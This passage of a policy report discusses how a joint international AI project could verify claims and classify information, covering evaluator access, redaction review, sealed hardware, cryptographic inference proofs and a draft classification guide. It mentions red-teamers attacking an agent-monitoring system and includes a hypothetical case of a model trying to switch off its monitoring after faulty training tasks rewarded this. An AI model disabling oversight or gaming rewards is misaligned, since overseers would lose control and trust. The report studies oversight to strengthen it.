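The emphasis on know-how goes back largely to a 1976 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force was chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. American officials then mostly asked whether a particular product was too advanced to sell to the Soviet bloc. The task force thought they should worry more about design and manufacturing know-how, because a country that learns how to design and make a product can go on to produce and improve its own instead of just having the ones it bought. RAND's researchers made the same argument fifty years later when they compared stolen weights with stolen insights.

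The task force also looked at how know-how spreads. Sales of finished goods and trade literature transfer little of it. Building a complete factory for the buyer, training its engineers or forming a joint venture transfers a lot, because experts spend months teaching the buyer's or partner's staff. By this standard, a joint project in which a rival's engineers work beside everyone else is about the most effective way to transfer know-how, regardless of the document rules in the project's guide. The project could instead give a rival seats on the board and the inspection staff, but not on the team that trains the models.

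Bucy's distinction between products and know-how fits AI models less well than jet engines. A jet engine wears out, and its buyer can't use it to make more engines. Model weights are also a finished product, but whoever holds them can copy, fine-tune and distill the model. The task force did recommend controls on one class of products, the key manufacturing and test equipment that buyers could use to make other advanced goods. A model that does useful AI research belongs in this class.

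#### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department added model weights to its export controls. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption applied the uplift test, since a rival gains nothing from a secret model that is worse than one it can download. Whenever a more powerful open model came out, the closed models it surpassed became exempt automatically, without any official having to review a guide.

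Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the whole rule, which also covered chip exports, and told its staff not to enforce it. The department objected mainly to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a control on model weights could have worked.

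The next large American measure on frontier models was voluntary. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, and rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. The order also requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and for setting the threshold at which a model falls under the scheme, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models have reached that threshold.

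AI secrecy reverses the usual nuclear arrangement. The government keeps secret how it measures what a model does, and leaves the knowledge of how to build one to the companies. It has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A realistic hacking test contains working attacks, and developers who knew the exact threshold could train their models to score just below it. But if only one member of a joint board can measure a limit, the board can't enforce it.

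## How can a board check claims whose evidence it may not see?

A partner that can't run tests or write incident reports and risk assessments itself has to trust whoever does. Anthropic's risk reports and model descriptions already run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

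A company can leave out serious facts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic reported it in August.

A joint project could let a few trusted people read the evidence, or let a machine process it and release only the answer. Every version of this still lets something out:

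| Method | Who or what handles the evidence | What the board gets | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or embedded evaluators | A few people whom all partners accept | Their conclusions | Anything an evaluator leaks |
| Review of redactions | An outside reader of the full text | An opinion on each removal | Hints about what is missing |
| Reading room | Governors or their advisers | Their own impression | Whatever they can memorise |
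| Sealed hardware | A program that both sides have inspected | A score | A chance to attack the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | The project's own computers | Confirmation that a particular model gave a particular answer | The model's architecture, and the text of the answer |

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

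On 15 October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, the testing organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They may publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in two lower tiers have less access, and those in the lowest need permission to publish.

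According to METR, one of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that requires embedded evaluators, but so far their access depends on company promises. A joint project could write that access into its treaty so that managers could not withdraw it after a bad report.

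#### What the evaluators could tell the public

On 5 November METR published an in-depth investigation into how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports its conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

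Readers could not check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic thus applied the uplift test itself. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. A board voting on a pause would want that analysis more than almost anything else in the document.

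Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement suggested. This may be because the investigation had begun months earlier.

The hidden evidence was also ambiguous, which is a bigger difficulty for a board. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A board that receives only a conclusion gets one group's reading of such evidence. It would learn more if two teams saw the same files and wrote their conclusions separately. If they disagreed, the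 board would know that the evidence was ambiguous, and a rival's engineers would learn nothing from that.

Staffing is another weak point. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six evaluators will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

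Adding evaluators, however, means more people know the recipe and thieves have another organisation to break into. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Vouching for the missing passages

An outside reviewer can make a redacted report more credible by reading the full text and giving an opinion on the redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers asked how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

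Anthropic removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would have explained the fifth removal more fully, and thought the company could have published part of one passage with little harm. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR's later reviews of Anthropic turned out very differently:

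| Published in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, on sabotage | The full report, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of its own report, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Nothing |
| 5 November, on AI research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

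Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), altogether, but didn't. The company had the most to remove from the review for which METR had seen the most material. Deeper access therefore makes the evaluators' conclusions better founded but harder for anyone else to check.

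METR's question about whether a redaction matters to the conclusion is the most useful of the four for a board. If the reviewer answers yes, the treaty could require a second reviewer, chosen by other partners, to read the redacted passage before the vote.

The right to ask questions may matter as much to a board as the right to read the full text, because reviewing redactions can't reveal information that was never in the report. METR asked questions and learned that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had methodological problems. A board would want to know both facts, and neither would help a rival train a model.

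### Reading rooms

Partners could also read sensitive papers in a supervised room, without copying them. During the trade talks between the European Union and the United States, Germany's economy ministry opened such a room for members of parliament in February 2016. They could read the negotiating texts for two hours at a time, without phones, and take only handwritten notes. Three months later Greenpeace published 248 pages of the texts, though the leak may not have come from a reading room.

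A reading room works best for material that is dangerous only in bulk, such as test transcripts. In two hours, someone reading 250 words a minute gets through 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens. Even if they remembered every word, they would leave with about a hundred-thousandth of the text it can take to distill DeepSeek's R1. But a reading room does not protect an algorithmic insight that fits into two sentences.

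### Showing yes or no without the measurement

Arms-control scientists have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which an inspector must confirm that an object is a real warhead but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. They developed the information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and displays only the result. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000. Detectors examined a plutonium weapon component in a closed container, and a green or red light showed the result for each of six properties, such as whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold.

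Green lights don't prove that the object is a warhead, because a suitable lump of plutonium would pass too. In 2014 physicists at Princeton proposed comparing the object with a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. Suppose 300 neutrons get through one spot of the genuine warhead. Its owner secretly loads the detector for that spot with 700 counts, and loads each of the other detectors with the number that a genuine warhead would bring up to 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through the first spot, the total there is 1,150. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which object, so the owner can't prepare a set to suit a fake.

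The physicists tested the idea in 2016 on patterns of metal cubes. No arms-control treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm that an object is a warhead.

### Running a test inside sealed hardware

The nearest equivalent for AI is a computer that keeps its memory encrypted even from the people who own it. An agreed test would run like this:

1. The partners write the test program together, inspect it and record a digital fingerprint of it.
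2. The computer measures each piece of software as it starts, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The project checks the signed measurement and releases the key to its encrypted weights only if it matches the agreed fingerprint. The testers do the same with their encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both, runs the model and grades the answers.
5. It releases the score and the number of attempts, then erases the rest.

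A state could test the project's model on classified weapons knowledge without showing the questions to anyone else or seeing the model's weights.

Companies already use most of the parts such a check would need. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which releases credentials to a machine only after checking its software. It also describes a similar design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs, which Anthropic called a sketch of early research. These systems protect users' data and the model weights. No rival states have publicly used one to test a frontier model.

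The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip and its maker, and the leading makers are American. The project also keeps the machine in its own building, which makes attacks easier. In 2025 researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors.

### Proofs that need no trust in the hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a board rely on mathematics instead of the chip maker's signature. This works because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a computer about a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, the computer can multiply both the answer and the original pair of tables by a random list of 1,000 numbers and compare the results, which takes about 3 million. If the answer were wrong, the results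 would almost certainly differ. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying such tables, and modern proof systems use related but more elaborate methods that also hide the numbers.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied the approach to a DeepSeek model. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a faster prototype, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

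| Step | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a fingerprint of the weights | The project | 39 minutes for each model, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Answer a request and produce a proof | The project | One H100 chip for about 110 tokens a second, roughly 72 times the chip time of ordinary processing |
| Send the proof | The project | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
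| Check it against the fingerprint | Any partner | 21 seconds on a single processor thread, with no AI chip |

An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. A thousand exam questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip less than three hours. This is fast enough for testing, but not for proving everything a heavily used model writes.

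A partner could further reduce the work of proving by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the project secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, a hundred random checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The project would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones the partner had picked. A board could then vote to release the model with a particular fingerprint, and every partner could check that the released service still used that model.

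FlashProve can't yet do this for a real service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack may use 100 million. It also needs a version of the model that computes in whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched this version's preferred token at every position, so an honest service running the ordinary version would fail an exact check. The repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

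FlashProve also hides too little for some purposes. It conceals the weights but not the architecture, and anyone checking a proof needs the prompt and the reply. In a hacking test, these are the transcripts a rival would most want. The project would have to extend the proof to cover the grading, so that partners could check the score without seeing the answers.

#### Training runs

Partners would also like proof of how the project trained a model, for example that a run stayed below 10^27 operations. In principle, a developer could publish fingerprints of the weights at short intervals during training, then prove that randomly chosen stretches followed the declared procedure.

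Nobody has done this for a frontier model. FlashProve covers only running a model, but its 72-fold overhead gives a rough idea of how much computing the proofs might need. At that rate, proving every step of a training run on 100,000 chips would occupy 7.2 million chips for the length of the run. Proving one step in a thousand would take 7,200 chips, which a large project could spare. Ordinary chips also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a checker has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheating developer could hide some computation in them.

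### Would rivals accept any of this?

David Sacks, one of President Trump's main AI advisers, argued in September that nobody could verify whether China was honouring a commitment on AI, whereas the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments could be verified. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

His objection is strongest for promises about what a state does at home, where inspectors would have to find undeclared data centres and training runs. A joint project's partners would also rely on such promises if they agreed to limit their own training. But most of what the board needs to check concerns one project at known sites, and the project's managers have a reason to want the partners to believe them because they need the partners' votes.

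The Soviet comparison also supports cooperation, because Washington and Moscow had to develop verification methods together. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their 1974 treaty on underground tests came into force in 1990. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country could protect its secrets by inspecting a foreign observation plane and its sensors before the flight, or by insisting on supplying the plane itself.

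A similar rule is harder to apply to AI hardware. Two physicists built a radiation detector for warhead inspections around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II computer, partly because a hidden change is easier to find in a chip with only a few thousand transistors. The H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion. A suspicious partner can check cryptographic proofs on its own computer, with software it has written itself, so it doesn't have to trust the project's chips.

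Evaluators are a harder problem because both sides would have to trust them. Washington would be unlikely to give a Chinese government scientist an employee's access to the training recipe, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing may also be suspicious of American safety proposals because Amodei's September essay combined them with measures to keep the United States ahead. Zhao added that China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that its rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory. A Chinese partner would therefore be asking the joint project to accept evaluators that China doesn't require its own companies to accept.

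The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, proposes inspectors to each state by name, and the state may refuse them. This right needs a limit, because Iran used it in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A joint AI project could list 60 qualified inspectors from countries without a frontier AI programme and let each of ten partners reject four, which would leave at least 20.

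Even with better proofs, the board would still need people inside the project. A fingerprint links an answer to a model, but it can't show that the project has no second, stronger model that it never submitted for testing. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model that it had no plans to sell. A governor would learn of a model like that only from the managers or from someone else who works in the building.

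## What would a classification guide for a joint AI project say?

Someone in the building would also have to decide, paper by paper, what the governors may read. A classification guide would settle most of these decisions in advance. No government or AI company appears to have published a guide for classifying what an AI project produces, but several documents cover part of what one would contain.

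### Schemes that already exist

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is a general manual for officials who write such guides. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) reported that in February 2024 Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said he had to finish guidelines for large language models before he could call his mission complete. The guidelines were meant to inform the military's use of such models, so they probably covered little about training recipes. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published them.

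Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting AI information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names two main kinds of sensitive information, model weights and research ideas, but neither covers a compute plan or an incident report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts information into structural, procedural, operational and technical types. Its technical type includes both weights and evaluation records, which a joint project would need to separate. It treats structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, as fairly insensitive, but in a project with rival members the minutes would record what each government asked and what worried it.

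*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable state attackers. It sorts jobs rather than documents into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access to custody of the weights. RAND's report on algorithmic insights (Brass-Gershovich et al.) does not match security measures to kinds of insight, because one training recipe can exist as code, as documents and in its developers' heads. A guide can partly meet this objection if its entries describe facts rather than files, so that the same entry covers an email and a conversation.

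The closest published scheme is in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). It sets out three levels of detail at which a company could inform outside evaluators:

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics the company left out, and dual-use topics it kept | Share of the data with dual-use information | Full composition and filtering methods |
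| Internal evaluations | Statements about the results, such as yes or no | Method, sample size and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | A list | Error rates, thresholds and design of the filters | Direct access to the filters and their training data |

A joint project could borrow the levels, but it couldn't choose between them the way a company does. A company can show more to evaluators it trusts, whereas a joint project has to give every governor, including the rival's, enough information to vote. The scheme sets no dates for secrecy to end, and neither do the three tiers that Thurnherr proposed for AI safety institutes. She also recommends splitting her categories more finely.

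### A draft guide

The guide below is an example written for this report, and no project has adopted it. It combines the American secrecy rules with the evidence on what would help a rival. "Governors" means the representatives of all partner states, including the rival. "Reviewers" are a small team from countries with no frontier AI programme, whom every partner accepts and who may read anything on the project's premises. "Staff" means only the employees who need the item for their work.

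| Item | Who may read it | When the restriction ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Nobody alone; two custodians act together | When a free model matches them on every ability the board limits | A rival with chips could run the model |
| Existence and purpose of each model, including internal ones | Governors | At release | Governors can't ask about a model they have never heard of |
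| Training recipe | Staff, each for their own part; reviewers | After two years | It spares a rival the experiments |
| Unpublished algorithmic insight | Staff; reviewers | After eight months for each doubling of efficiency, or when somebody else publishes it | A rival can use it in every later model |
| Size of an efficiency gain | Reviewers; governors get a range | Together with the insight behind it | A rival learns that there is something to find |
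| Data mixture: filters and proportions | Staff; reviewers | After 20 months | A rival could rebuild much of the data |
| Topics kept out of the training data | Governors | At release | It shows a safety measure without the filters |
| Cost, chips, dates, and total computation within a tenfold range | Governors | When the run ends | Governors approve the run and pay for it |
| Division of computation among stages and experiments | Staff; reviewers | After one year | It shows which stages are worth paying for |
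| Evaluation verdicts, scores, attempts and margins | Governors | At release | They decide most release votes |
| Elicitation prompts and tools | Testers; reviewers | After one year | They could improve a rival's models at once |
| Test tasks, graders and full transcripts | Testers; reviewers; governors get short random extracts | When the testers retire the test | A rival could train on them |
| Incident report: events, harm, dates, missed warnings, outline of the repair | Governors, within a day | When the repair is complete | It shows whether managers control their models |
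| Incident report: attack method | Maker of the flawed software; reviewers | When the maker has repaired the flaw | Attackers could reuse it |
| Causes and safety arguments that describe training | Reviewers; governors get the conclusion | After one year | They contain parts of the recipe |
| Risk assessments: estimates, conclusions and dissents | Governors | At release | They can change any vote |

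If governors can read an item from the start, the third column gives the date when the public can see it too. For all other items, it gives the date when governors can read them.

Several neighbouring rows separate the fact that the project does something from how it does it. For example, governors learn that the project kept pathogen research out of the data, but not how the filter recognises it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* makes the same split for nuclear weapons, and also separates totals from their breakdown. Officials presume that the figure for the Department of Energy's total stocks of special nuclear material is open, but only if it doesn't reveal the size of the weapons stockpile. The draft needs the same condition, because a total is safe to release only if nobody can use it to work out the details being protected.

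A precise entry can itself reveal a method, so the governors' copy of the guide could list only the general classes in the table, while the staff's copy gives each insight a codeword. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use ALPINE as an example because the word does not describe the insight.

The guide also can't settle everything, since some secrets belong to individual partners. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have private information to protect, as model owners do. If a state tests the model on its own classified weapons questions, that state should decide who reads them.

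### How long secrecy should last

The periods for methods come from the same formula as the time a stolen method saves. If efficiency triples each year, a method that doubles it stays ahead for about eight months, and a recipe ten times as efficient stays ahead for about two years. Data gets a longer period because public collections have improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so a mixture twice as good would stay ahead for 20 months. The one-year periods are rougher guesses.

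American officials may protect key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction for 75 years, more than a hundred times as long as the eight months for a twofold insight. Weapon designs keep their value, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

Whether two years is long enough to restrict the recipe depends on how fast public recipes improve. If they improve threefold a year, a tenfold advantage shrinks to about 1.1-fold (10/9) after two years. At the slowest estimate, 1.57-fold a year, the advantage is still about fourfold. Reviewers should therefore compare the recipe with the best public one before the restriction ends, and be able to extend the restriction once, for a year.

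Knowledge about weapons does not become obsolete as AI advances. If a transcript contains working instructions for a nerve agent, they will be as dangerous in 2050 as they are now. Such passages should follow the rules for weapons secrets even when the rest of the transcript is declassified.

A document that mixes the two kinds of knowledge can stay classified longer than most of its contents need to. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires anyone who writes a document from several classified sources to give it the longest secrecy period among them. One sentence about a nerve agent could thus keep a whole release report classified for 25 years, even if everything else in it would be declassified within months, so that sentence should go in an annex.

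The dates also have to bind the people who own the secrets. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the CIA released the total intelligence budget for 1997, $26.6 billion, but kept the totals from three, four and five decades earlier secret. The newsletter said the reverse would make more sense. If a project's managers could renew any secrecy period at will, they might also end up releasing recent information while older information stayed secret.

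### Sorting the papers for one vote

Suppose the staff ask the board to release a model that partners and customers would use through the project's own computers. The staff could sort their paper like this:

| Line in the staff's paper | Version for all governors | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, costs and expected income | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Hacking test: 70 of 500 attempts succeeded (14%); the limit is 20% | Unchanged, with the previous model's 9% | Scores for each task |
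| Special prompts and a little extra training raised that score from 8% to 14% | The rise, the 600 hours of work, and an estimate that others might add 4 points | The prompts and the training method |
| Outside testers had the model for one week | Unchanged | Nothing |
| One partner's secret weapons test: under the limit | The verdict, and which state ran the test | Nothing; the questions stay with that state |
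| The model refused 4,960 of 5,000 dangerous requests | The figures and ten random refusals | The 40 requests that got through |
| In two test runs the model tried to switch off its monitoring | What it did, when, and how staff responded | Full transcripts |
| Broken tasks in one training stage had rewarded this | Faulty tasks had rewarded it; staff cut their share from 6% to 0.5% | The stage and the tasks |
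| General reasoning test: 61%, the same as last year's larger model | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Training took 2.5 × 10^25 operations | Between 10^25 and 10^26 | The exact total and its division among stages |
| One engineer thinks a skilled attacker could pass the 20% limit | Her estimate and the staff's reply | The flaw behind her estimate, until staff repair it |

Every line of the guide leaves something in the governors' version, so nobody can remove a subject without leaving a trace. Where the annex holds more, the governors get a note on what kind of material is there and whether the reviewers think it could change the vote.

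The governors can do most of their work from the middle column. The worst case on hacking is 18%, just inside the limit, and the dissenting engineer thinks even that is too low. Knowing that outside testers had one week would not help a rival, but it might persuade a governor to postpone the vote. One week is also realistic. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week each, although the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

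The line on refusals shows how a summary can hide a serious weakness. Forty failures in 5,000 requests is a rate of 0.8%, but if all 40 came from the 50 requests about pathogens, the model failed 80% of the time on the subject that matters most. The staff should therefore include a table of failures by subject in the governors' version. A rival couldn't use that table to train a model, and the 40 requests, which would help someone misuse the model, can stay in the annex.

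### When two harmless figures reveal a third

The staff withheld the exact amount of computation because of the line above it. Suppose last year's report stated that the larger model used 10^26 operations and scored 61%. If this year's report gave 2.5 × 10^25 operations for the same score, any governor could divide one figure by the other:

10^26 / (2.5 × 10^25) = 4.

Read together, two reports can reveal that the project now needs a quarter of the computation it once did for the same result, even if neither report contains that fact. This is called compilation. Under the Obama administration's classification order, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the ordinary test for secrecy, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

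The calculation doesn't show where the gain came from. The project might have found a better architecture or better data. It might have distilled the new model from the larger one, in which case a rival without a similar teacher couldn't do the same. Or the 2.5 × 10^25 figure might leave out a long stage of post-training. A rival would have to investigate all of these possibilities.

How much the rival learns also depends on the time between the reports. If efficiency generally triples in a year, a fourfold gain over a year is only a third more than expected and hardly worth hiding. If the reports were three months apart, normal progress would account for a factor of about 1.3, and the rival would learn from the remaining factor of three that the project had found something unusual.

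Because the governors' version gives a range, a partner that knows last year's figure can tell only that the gain is between nothing and tenfold. Governors can still check whether the run stayed below a limit of 10^27 operations. But the range no longer hides the gain if another paper gives precise figures for the chips and the length of the run, so the staff have to check new figures against old ones. Forty figures make 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), and some secrets can be worked out only from three figures together. Software could do most of this checking from a record of everything the governors have received, and the record should also include outsiders' estimates of the project's computation.

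The guide should settle in advance that scores take priority and that computation appears only as a range. If staff disclose the exact computation, they can't undo the mistake, because the governors will remember the figure. Staff could then hide the efficiency gain only by withholding the score, which the board needs far more than the exact computation.

Managers could also abuse the rule, since someone with enough imagination can infer a third fact from almost any two. A simple safeguard would be to require managers to write down the inference for the reviewers, as in the division above. If they can't, both items go to the governors.

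### Who applies the guide

Whoever sorts the papers strongly influences the vote. The simplest choice is the leading state, which has trained officials and a working secrecy system, but American practice with AI tests shows why the other partners would object. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the secret hacking tests, the director of the National Security Agency has to consult only other American officials before deciding which models are covered, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

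*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such measures quietly move the question of who may use these models out of open politics and into national security. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics warned Washington might be deciding in private who gets a head start. These complaints are about a system that developers join voluntarily, and partner states that had paid for a joint project would have stronger grounds to complain.

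A joint panel of all the partners would be fairer, but its members would have to read a secret to rule on it, so the rival's member would see it. Voting would also cause problems. On a panel of nine, any four members could force the release of a secret if withholding it took six votes, or hide an embarrassing test result if disclosure took six. A panel could still write the general guide, because the classes in the draft table contain no secrets, and leave decisions on individual papers to someone else.

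*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", people who see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Reviewers from countries without a frontier programme would play a similar role between states, but they would make the project less secure. At the highest of RAND's security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A project with reviewers from several countries can't meet that standard for anything those reviewers read. It can use a measure from the level below, which is to put a unique hidden marker in each reviewer's copy so that a leaked page can be traced to its reader.

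The reviewers also need rules for challenges. The impartial review and the appeal in the Obama administration's order would suit a board if they took days instead of months. If governors got their papers 15 working days before a vote, the staff could have three days to answer a challenge, the reviewers three more and an appeals panel four. That would leave governors five days to read any material that was released.

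A missed deadline should work against the side that benefits from delay. If the managers missed a deadline on a release, the vote would wait, so they would have a strong reason to hurry. If they missed one on a proposed pause, training would stop until they answered, because delay would otherwise suit managers who want to keep training.

The guide also needs a rule for new findings that fit no entry. Under the American order, an employee without the power to classify protects such information, and the responsible agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A joint project could shorten that to five working days. The order also suspends officials who skip their yearly training, which must cover how to avoid excessive secrecy. A project could also suspend managers whose decisions reviewers repeatedly overturn.

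### Hiding failures or leaking methods

A rough calculation can help with decisions that remain close. Suppose staff want to withhold the cause of an incident from the board. Telling the board would give the rival about one week of progress, while withholding the cause creates a 2% chance that the board approves a dangerous model it would otherwise have refused. If the partners would give up a year of their lead to avoid that mistake, the expected harm from secrecy is 2% of 52 weeks, or about one week, which roughly equals the harm from telling the board. If the chance were 5%, telling the board would clearly be better.

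The partners won't agree on these numbers. The rival's governor would count the leaked week as a gain and argue for disclosure every time, and the managers would probably underestimate the chance that the board was about to make a mistake. This is another reason to leave close cases to reviewers who gain nothing from either decision.

When reviewers are unsure, facts about what a model can do and what went wrong should stay open by default, as under the American order. Facts about how to build a model should stay closed until somebody decides otherwise, as under the nuclear rule, because they can be released later but can't be made secret again once they are out.

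A withheld warning is different, because the model may already be in use by the time the warning comes out. So if staff can't separate a warning from the method before the vote, the reviewers should read the whole passage and tell the governors what it means for their decision. They should do the same whenever a passage would embarrass the manager who wants to withhold it.
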